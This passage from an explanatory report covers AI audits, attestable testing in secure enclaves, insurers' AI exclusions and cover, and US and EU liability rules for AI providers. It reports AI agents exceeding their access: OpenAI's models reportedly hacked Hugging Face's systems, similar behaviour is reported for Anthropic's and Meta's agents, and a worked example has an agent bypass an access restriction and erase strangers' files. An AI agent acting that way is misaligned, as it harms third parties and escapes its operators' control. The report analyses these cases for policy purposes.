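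In the earlier example, proof of the provider's care was worth buying if it cost less than $10,000 per deployer. A $1 million audit would therefore be worth buying if more than 100 deployers shared the cost, which is a small number for a large provider.

Hardly any developer has had such an audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist, and they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They counted among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the paper's assessment of that review is not independent. They also mentioned an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2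 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

Under the proposed rules, an auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, the same inference Grossman expected buyers to make. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, as in Gujarat's reformed system.

### A test inside secure hardware

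An audit report asks its readers to trust the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a scheme in which a computer chip vouches for part of the work. It relies on an enclave, a sealed section of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs there. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract and uses it to sign a record of the software in the enclave. The scheme works as follows:

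1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both, which the provider and the auditor check against the published version.
3. The provider encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and each sends its file to the enclave. Neither can see the other's.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
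5. The chip signs a record that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later asks a question, an enclave loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the log. Otherwise, the customer receives the answer with a signed record that links it to the tested model.

The check at the moment of use helps deployers who rent access, because it lets them confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. Keeping the test questions secret also helps deployers, because a provider that has never seen them cannot train its model to pass.

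Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
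| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about twice as much as on the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as on the graphics chip, the kind of hardware firms usually run models on. (The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip.) The extra time matters more than the extra money. A tester needs 3,000 answers to be confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. At 200 tokens each, they would take almost four days and cost about $35 in the enclave, compared with 50 minutes and 72 cents on the graphics chip.

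Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the extra cost to about five times, but at the time an enclave could not span several chips, and the largest models need many. The scheme lets a provider test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model came from the full one. The two may not behave alike, as the gap between 51.4 and 58.9 percent suggests. Everyone must also trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon.

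### Accurate results on the wrong questions

Even a test result that nobody could fake may understate how often the agency's chatbot gives wrong answers. Suppose the model gets 0.5 percent of ordinary legal questions wrong, but 8 percent of questions about cancellation rights in small countries. Questions of the second kind make up 2 percent of the provider's test and 40 percent of what the agency's travelers ask.

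- The provider's test finds an error rate of 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 8% = 0.65%.
- The agency's travelers meet an error rate of 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.5%.

Even if an auditor confirmed the 0.65 percent figure and a chip signed it, the agency would still see more than five times as many errors.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system or company drawn from an accurate finding about one part of it. An auditor may examine the best-known version of a model while customers use a version made for them. The model may stay the same while its instructions, filters, data sources or tools change. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it can use other software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each report to list its assumptions and expire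 when one no longer holds.

The agency can close much of the gap by testing the model with its own instructions and its travelers' questions. The computing would cost less than a meal. Someone still has to write the questions and grade the answers, which a trade association could do once for all its members.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

An insurer that cannot judge a customer's AI can decline to cover it. A US business's basic insurance against lawsuits is commercial general liability insurance, and many insurers use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO forms that exclude generative AI became available. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

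| Form | Harm it excludes when it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel. If the agency's chatbot falsely told travelers that a hotel had failed a health inspection, and the hotel sued, an insurer could use CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 to refuse the claim. These exclusions apply because of the claim's connection to AI, so no audit or test result would restore the cover. Such an exclusion gives a business a reason to avoid AI, but the only reason it leaves to use AI carefully is the loss the business now bears itself.

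*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are regulatory filings, so the number of policies with an exclusion is unknown. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write ISO's forms told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

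The forms would have little effect on claims over bad legal advice that costs a traveler money, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. Professional liability insurance does, and insurers have started to address AI there too. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the broker Willis that insurers moved during 2025 toward either explicit terms or absolute exclusions. The article also reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies not written with agents in mind. AIUC sells an alternative to those policies, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

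Brokers and some insurers resist broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer added that in many losses, no one will be able to separate AI from the other causes. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit AI cover, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. The insurer CFC, for instance, added AI to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

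### Cover that comes with a certificate

AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that its co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of carmakers. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and that certified firms must undergo adversarial testing by outsiders every quarter. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, an auditor must review the agent's production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributed to the standard.

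For a deployer, this is stronger evidence than a system card because the tests cover the finished agent, not only the model inside it. Its independence is less clear. The vendor chooses its auditor and which of its agents to submit. AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. However, a certifier that pays claims loses money when its certificate is wrong, unlike the auditor in Blakely, which lost nothing when the Peanut Corporation's plant turned out to be filthy. How much AIUC would lose depends on how it divides claims with the Lloyd's of London underwriters who back the cover.

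A buyer should also ask for the insurance policy itself. Stan reported that Lovable, whose AI writes software, was the first coding platform to earn the certificate, and that the certificate gives its customers insurance against the failures the standard targets. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by the AI security testing company Mindgard, describes the insurance as a separate purchase after certification. If Mindgard is right, some certified agents have no insurance.

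### Cowbell's policy for small firms

On November 10, 2026, the US insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), an "AI Incident" triggers coverage. Such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, discriminating, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy may pay the business's own costs, such as investigating the incident and recovering money the tool sent by mistake. It may also pay for lawsuits over discrimination, copyright, injury or property damage, including some that the ISO forms exclude.

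One of Cowbell's examples resembles the travel agency's problem. A bookkeeping firm's agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without human review, and the clients sue over the penalties. A chatbot that misstates a cancellation deadline should also count as an incident.

Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means state regulators have not approved its terms and state funds generally do not pay claims if the insurer fails. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no admitted product existed to replace the excluded cover.

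| Policy | What triggers payment | Limit | Evidence the insurer asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Nothing that arises out of generative AI | Zero for such claims | None would restore cover |
| Cover linked to AIUC-1 | Failures that the standard aims to prevent | No figure in Stan's account | Audit of code, settings and logs, and quarterly adversarial tests |
| Cowbell's AI liability policy | An "AI Incident" | No figure in Bacudo's account | How the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have, and who controls them |

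The AI-specific factors that Cowbell weighs for its AI liability policy do not include how well the provider tested the underlying model. In April, Cowbell (2026) launched Prime One, a cyber policy for larger firms with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. It expressly covers AI-related incidents, with limits of up to $10 million.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, an incident it called "unprecedented" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026)). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar behavior by their own agents. Nobody reported damage, so the incidents did not cost insurers much, but they exposed doubts about what cyber insurance covers. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) is based on interviews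 with eight executives.

A cyber policy typically pays for losses caused by a specific security event, such as a hacker's unauthorized access. A company in Hugging Face's position has a fairly ordinary claim because someone else's software entered its systems without permission, though the insurer might dispute whether an AI agent counts as an attacker. If a company gives its own agent network access to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits a flaw and exposes private data, the claim is harder because there is no hacker and the company granted the access itself.

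Insurers also worried that they had few past claims from which to set a price, and that one popular model could cause losses at many customers at once, the shared failure that Xu and colleagues analyzed. Some insurers might treat a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as an ordinary business loss. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, added the concern that agents would make attacks more common.

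Even so, most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. The insurer QBE said it would still pay when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. Executives said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for shared failures.

### Whether a safer model costs less to insure

If insurers charged businesses less for using a well-tested model, providers would profit from proving they had taken care, even without promising an indemnity. Suppose an audited model cuts a customer's chance of a $250,000 claim from 2 percent a year to 1.6 percent. A fair discount is $1,000 a year per customer. For 1,000 insured customers, the discounts would total $1 million a year, the price of an AAL-2 audit, and the provider could capture some of those savings through higher fees or new customers.

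There is little evidence that this happens yet. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, but their example is an underwriting standard AIUC had proposed, not a price a customer had paid. Cowbell assesses customers on their own conduct. It may therefore reward an agency for supervising its chatbot, which addresses the deployer's half of the two-sided moral hazard, but it would treat customers of a careful provider and a careless one alike.

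Insurers cannot easily tell which models are safer by looking at claims, which Doyle described in October as very limited so far. An insurer would need about 17,000 customers using each model for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between annual claim rates of 2 and 1.6 percent. By then the provider would probably have replaced the model. An insurer that wants to price by model therefore needs the same audits and tests as a deployer, and it has more money than a deployer to pay for them.

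An insurer that settles an agency's claim usually takes over the agency's right to sue whoever caused the loss, including the provider, but the limits in the agency's contract still apply. If the agency pays the provider $24,000 a year and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the insurer can recover at most $24,000 of a $250,000 payment.

### Selling proof and payment together

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification and liability to become the valuable part of the AI business. In their model, AI rapidly lowers the cost of any task whose results can be measured, but the cost of checking those results falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. Firms are then tempted to use unchecked work, since they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm. Reliable checking, proof of where a result came from, and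 willingness to pay if it is wrong remain scarce. They predict that companies will sell insured results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

The economics of warranties gives a reason to sell audits and insurance together. A firm that can check an agent's work knows the odds of failure better than an outside insurer does, so it can charge less for the same coverage. Customers can also trust a checker more if it pays for its own mistakes. AIUC's bundle fits this prediction, and so does Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). General liability insurers' retreat from AI coverage also fits, if they are leaving because they cannot check what they would be covering. Cyber insurers are a counterexample so far, since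 most still cover AI-related incidents despite being unsure how to price them.

The prediction also assumes that the firm that does the checking can afford to pay claims. If one faulty update to a popular model cost 100 of Harbor's customers $200,000 each, the claims would total $20 million, twice what the company raised. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI model used to check another may share its blind spots. A seller that relied on such checks would set its price too low and face its largest claims when the checks failed for all its customers at once.

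## Laws and bills that link liability to disclosure

An insurer can refuse to cover a travel agency that cannot show how it supervises its chatbot, but it cannot demand anything from the model's provider, because the two have no contract. Legislatures can impose requirements on providers directly. By December 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Europe had written four quite different rules linking a provider's liability to what it must disclose. The European rule takes effect that month, and the other three are bills or drafts in the US Congress.

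A hypothetical accident makes these laws and bills easier to compare. A travel agency builds an agent on a provider's model to change customers' bookings. On a home-exchange club's website, the agent bypasses an access restriction because of a flaw in the model and erases the private files of 100 members. Recovering the files costs $5,000 per member, or $500,000 in all. The members are not the agency's customers and have signed nothing with either firm. The agency pays the provider $24,000 a year, and their contract caps the provider's liability at that amount.

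Suppose the provider has 1,000 such customers, and each has a 1 percent chance of this accident every year. The flaw causes $5 million of harm a year on average. The provider could find and repair it, and keep it out of later versions, for $1 million a year. If the agencies pay the victims and recover only the cap, the flaw costs the provider $240,000 a year, so the provider has no financial reason to look for the flaw.

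### Lawsuits instead of new rules

In the fall of 2026, the Trump administration argued that the threat of lawsuits would keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules.

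The threat works only if victims can win. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and neither the agency nor the provider intended the agent to break into anything. The club's members could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove what a careful firm would have done differently, and it is unclear whether the company that built the model or the one that used it is to blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be responsible under existing law. Courts may yet find a way to avoid that outcome. Ramakrishnan suggests in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, judges could let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. An agent that gets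 around an access restriction and destroys files would probably qualify.

Members of Congress have proposed quicker remedies. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, it would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

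In addition to the administration's lawsuits, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and fix any harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given the most advanced developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Immunity in return for publication

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would offer developers a trade. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the bill in June 2025. A developer that publishes enough about its product would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to provide:

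- a public model card covering the sources of the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards, at least as rigorous as the cards of its industry peers
- a public model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that the model receives, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers
- clear documentation for professionals on known limitations, ways the product fails, and the work it suits.

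The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each. It would also have to update everything it disclosed within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it updated late, it would lose the immunity only if the delay caused the harm.

Developers now publish much less than this, so the offer might lead them to disclose a good deal more. A professional's client would lose any claim against the developer. The client could still sue the professional, but if the bill is read literally, the professional could not recover the money from the developer either. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes the senator as saying that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".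 Claims for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud and knowing misrepresentation would survive, so a developer that lied in its model card could still be sued.

The travel agency's accident falls outside the bill because its staff are not licensed professionals. If a lawyer had used the same agent for a client, the members of the home-exchange club might also lose their claim against the provider, even though they were not clients, because the bill limits the immunity by who uses the product, not by who sues. It is less clear whether erasing a stranger's files counts as an "error". The bill defines an error as a misleading or incomplete output or action that a developer could foresee would cause harm, or as a failure at a task the product is presented as able to do.

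The main objection to this trade is that a provider can publish a risk without reducing it. If the provider's 1,000 customers were all law firms and the immunity applied, the provider would owe nothing whether or not it repaired the flaw. Disclosure would be worth up to $5 million a year to the provider, but it would gain nothing from the repair beyond any effect on sales. The Institute for Law & AI made a similar argument about SB 1047, a California bill that would have judged developers partly by their safety plans. The institute wants AI companies to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than which requirements they must meet. Disclosure under the RISE Act could still reduce harm, because a lawyer who reads about the flaw can keep the agent away from other people's websites, and professionals are probably better than most users at acting on a warning.

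Two details in the wording weaken the incentive to test. The model card only has to match what industry peers publish, and most of them publish little about risk. The 30-day deadline for a new failure runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a developer that stops looking for failures after release never triggers it.

As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's record of the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill's proposed start date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

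### Contract terms that courts would not enforce

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make developers liable for much more. Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 with Hawley, a Republican. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, for which the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The bill counts financial loss as harm, so a traveler who lost only money could sue. The Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* quotes Durbin's argument that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

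The bill would require changes to standard AI contracts by forbidding a developer to include any term in a contract with a deployer that waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from the product. Courts would not enforce such a term. A cap of $24,000 on a loss of $500,000 looks unreasonable, but the bill sets no figure, so judges would have to decide which caps are reasonable.

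The bill does not mention clauses that require the customer to indemnify the provider. A provider could argue that such a clause leaves the victims' rights intact and only settles who pays in the end. A model bill on catastrophic harm from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, closes this gap by voiding any contract that forces others to indemnify a frontier developer.

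If the members sued both firms, a court would have to dismiss the agency on request, as long as the provider was within the court's reach and able to pay the likely judgment, and the agency had not substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the provider is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the agency may have to pay everything the provider would have owed. It could then seek indemnification, which is worth little against an insolvent firm. This rule gives an agency a strong reason to check, before signing, whether a provider could pay a large claim.

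When the provider is solvent, the bill has the same weakness as a full indemnity. An agency that gave its agent far too much access, or never looked at what it did, has neither modified the model nor intentionally misused it. If the agency counts only as a deployer, it would be dismissed from the case, although it might still be liable under state law. But this agency wrote its own agent, and the bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system. A court could therefore treat the agency as the developer of the agent and the provider as the developer of the model, and hold both liable. An agency that bought a finished agent from a specialist would have a much stronger argument that it is only a deployer.

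The members would not need to examine the model's internals, because a jury could infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect ordinarily causes, unless other causes fully explain it. A product that violated a safety regulation would be defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Compliance would count in the developer's favor but would not rule out a defect.

The bill does not require developers to publish anything, but it gives them reasons both for and against disclosure. A developer that fails to warn of a risk it knew about, or should have foreseen, is liable for the harm, so it has a reason to warn. But the bill defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" of the product. A statement in a system card that the model respects access restrictions 99.9 percent of the time could qualify, so the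 developer's lawyers might advise it to publish something vaguer.

The rules would also apply to suits over harm that occurred before the law passed, which according to the National Law Review raises concerns about fairness and due process. Payments for past harm compensate victims, but they come too late to change the care a firm took. In June 2026, the *AI LEAD Act* page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us still listed referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. A broader AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn includes a title with the same section headings as the AI LEAD Act (Office of Sen. Blackburn), so the idea may continue even if the original bill fails. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in January 2027.

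### Evidence on a court's order

Of the four, only the EU's directive on defective products is already law. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market from that day.

If the agency and the club's members were in Europe, the agency would be the manufacturer of the agent, and the provider would be the manufacturer of a component. The European Union defines a component to include services connected to a product, so a model that the agency reaches through the provider's servers should count as one. The members could claim the full $500,000 from either firm without proving carelessness. The provider could not reduce what it owes them by blaming the agency's vague instructions, but it may avoid liability if the defect lies in the design of the agency's product.

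The members would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They know almost nothing about the model, so the directive gives them three kinds of help:

1. **Disclosure.** Once the members present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential.
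2. **Presumption of a defect.** If the defendant fails to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. **Help with complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the members need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

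A defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The penalty for withholding evidence works like the inference that Grossman expected buyers to draw, except that a judge draws it, and a judge may be less trusting than the students in the laboratory experiment. The problem of Dye's ignorant seller remains, because a provider that never ran a test has no result to withhold. The help with complex cases and the presumption from an obvious malfunction each partly cover that situation.

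Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, so a provider that could have found the flaw with a known test cannot use the defense, even if it never ran the test. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control, such as a new version of its model, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

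The members would do best to sue both firms, because the agency can produce its instructions and logs but only the provider has the test results. This evidence reaches a court after the harm, and perhaps under seal, so it does not help the next agency choose a model. The documentation duties in the AI Act are meant to help with that choice.

The directive's ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so the contract's cap may still hold if the agency pays the members and then claims the money from the provider. The directive explicitly upholds one kind of contract term between firms, in which the agency integrates a small company's software and agrees to waive recourse against that company. This rule protects startups, but it leaves the agency with the whole loss in the part of the chain where suppliers are least able to pay.

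The directive does not cover every victim. If the agent had erased a hotel's business records, the hotel could claim nothing under it, and neither could a customer whose agent lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses from its AI agent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, then withdrew it. In Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

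### Government evaluators inside the company

The European design collects evidence only after an accident. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would collect much of it beforehand. The three published an outline on November 19, 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules.

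Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three current bills on frontier AI. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The other two bills, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government evaluators.

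That liability rule fits the case of the erased files best. Nobody intended the agent to get around the restriction, and the members are third parties, so the provider would pay. The provider would also have shown its model to the evaluators before release. When evaluators choose their own tests, the company can't pick the samples, which was the weakness of the Peanut Corporation's certificates. The evaluators might still miss the flaw if it appeared only with the agency's instructions and tools, but liability gives the provider a reason to look for flaws they miss.

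The bill's effect depends on details that the sponsors may still change. If a provider could recover its payments from the agency by contract, the liability would matter much less to the provider. If passing the government's tests became a defense in court, the provider would have little reason to do more than pass. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. One Republican supports the bill, and it has not become law.

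### The erased files under each rule

The table assumes that the provider can pay damages and that every victim sues and wins wherever the law allows it. The last column shows the most the provider could save in damages by spending $1 million a year on finding and fixing the flaw.

| Rule | Who pays the $500,000 | Who must produce evidence | Provider's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US law, if victims can sue only the agency | The agency, which recovers at most $24,000; possibly nobody | Mainly the victims, who must prove carelessness | $240,000 |
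| RISE Act, if lawyers used the agent | The law firm, or nobody | The provider, to the public, before release | $0 |
| AI LEAD Act, if the agency counts only as a deployer | The provider | The victims, but a jury may infer a defect | $5 million |
| EU directive | Either firm, with recourse under national law | Whichever firm the victims sue, on a court's order | $240,000 to $5 million |
| SAFE AI Act draft, if contracts cannot shift the cost | The provider | The provider, to government evaluators, before release | $5 million |

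The range in the European row depends on whom the victims sue. If they all sue agencies and the cap holds, the provider saves $240,000 and does not repair the flaw. If victims collect from the provider in at least 16 percent of cases, the repair pays for itself. Under the AI LEAD Act, the provider needs to face only a fifth of the losses, so even a fairly low chance of being sued could be enough to justify the repair.

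A provider that has to pay damages would pass some of the cost on to customers through its fees, but it would still have an incentive to repair the flaw. Spread over 1,000 customers, the damages come to $5,000 a year each and the repair to $1,000. A provider that repairs the flaw could therefore undercut one that does not, without having to convince anyone that its model is safer.

### Safe harbors and the reply to them

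In the economic models of disclosure, fear of liability can lead a seller to test less. Internal documents make the problem worse because they can become evidence. Suppose that the repair costs $3 million a year instead of $1 million, and that victims who cannot show that the provider knew of the flaw recover a fifth of their losses. A provider that never tests expects to pay $1 million a year. One that tests and finds the flaw has created the evidence victims need to recover in full, so it must pay either $3 million for the repair or $5 million in damages. Not testing is therefore cheaper for the provider, even though the repair would save $2 million more than it costs.

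A safe harbor is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. Kolt and colleagues suggested legal protection for developers that report their test results. In its work on AI accountability, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked which safe harbors or liability waivers should protect research and trustworthy practices. The RISE Act is an unusually broad safe harbor, and VentureBeat describes it as a bargain in which developers must reveal how their models work to get legal protection.

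Supporters of liability reply that the bargain gives away too much. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argued in general terms that the prospect of judgments and settlements pushes companies toward safer practices. The Institute for Law & AI adds that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building. Ramakrishnan, who is more cautious, wants to extend negligence law but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers in ways that no change to liability rules could fix.

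The arithmetic above partly supports both sides. The provider avoids the test because its liability depends on what it knew. Under strict liability that victims can enforce, it would owe $5 million whether or not it had tested, so it would test and spend the $3 million. The fear of creating evidence is therefore strongest under negligence rules, and the White House's preferred approach of using existing law would largely rely on those rules. Strict liability reduces that fear but does not end it, because victims still have to prove a defect and a damaging test report would help them. The European presumption reduces the remaining advantage of having no report.

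Lawmakers could also limit the use of published test results against a provider in court while still letting victims sue over the product. The US Federal Rules of Evidence already generally bar a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, so a company need not leave a hazard in place to protect its legal position. A comparable rule could keep published test results out of evidence and stop them from counting as express warranties. Results that the provider kept private would remain admissible, so publishing would be the safer choice. Victims would lose some evidence and have to rely more on logs and their own experts.

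The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on product liability would have courts consider rigorous pre-release testing when they decide whether a model is defective. Records of such testing would strengthen a provider's defense, as they do under the European directive, but would not guarantee that it wins. Under both, publishing a flaw would not excuse a provider that could have repaired it.
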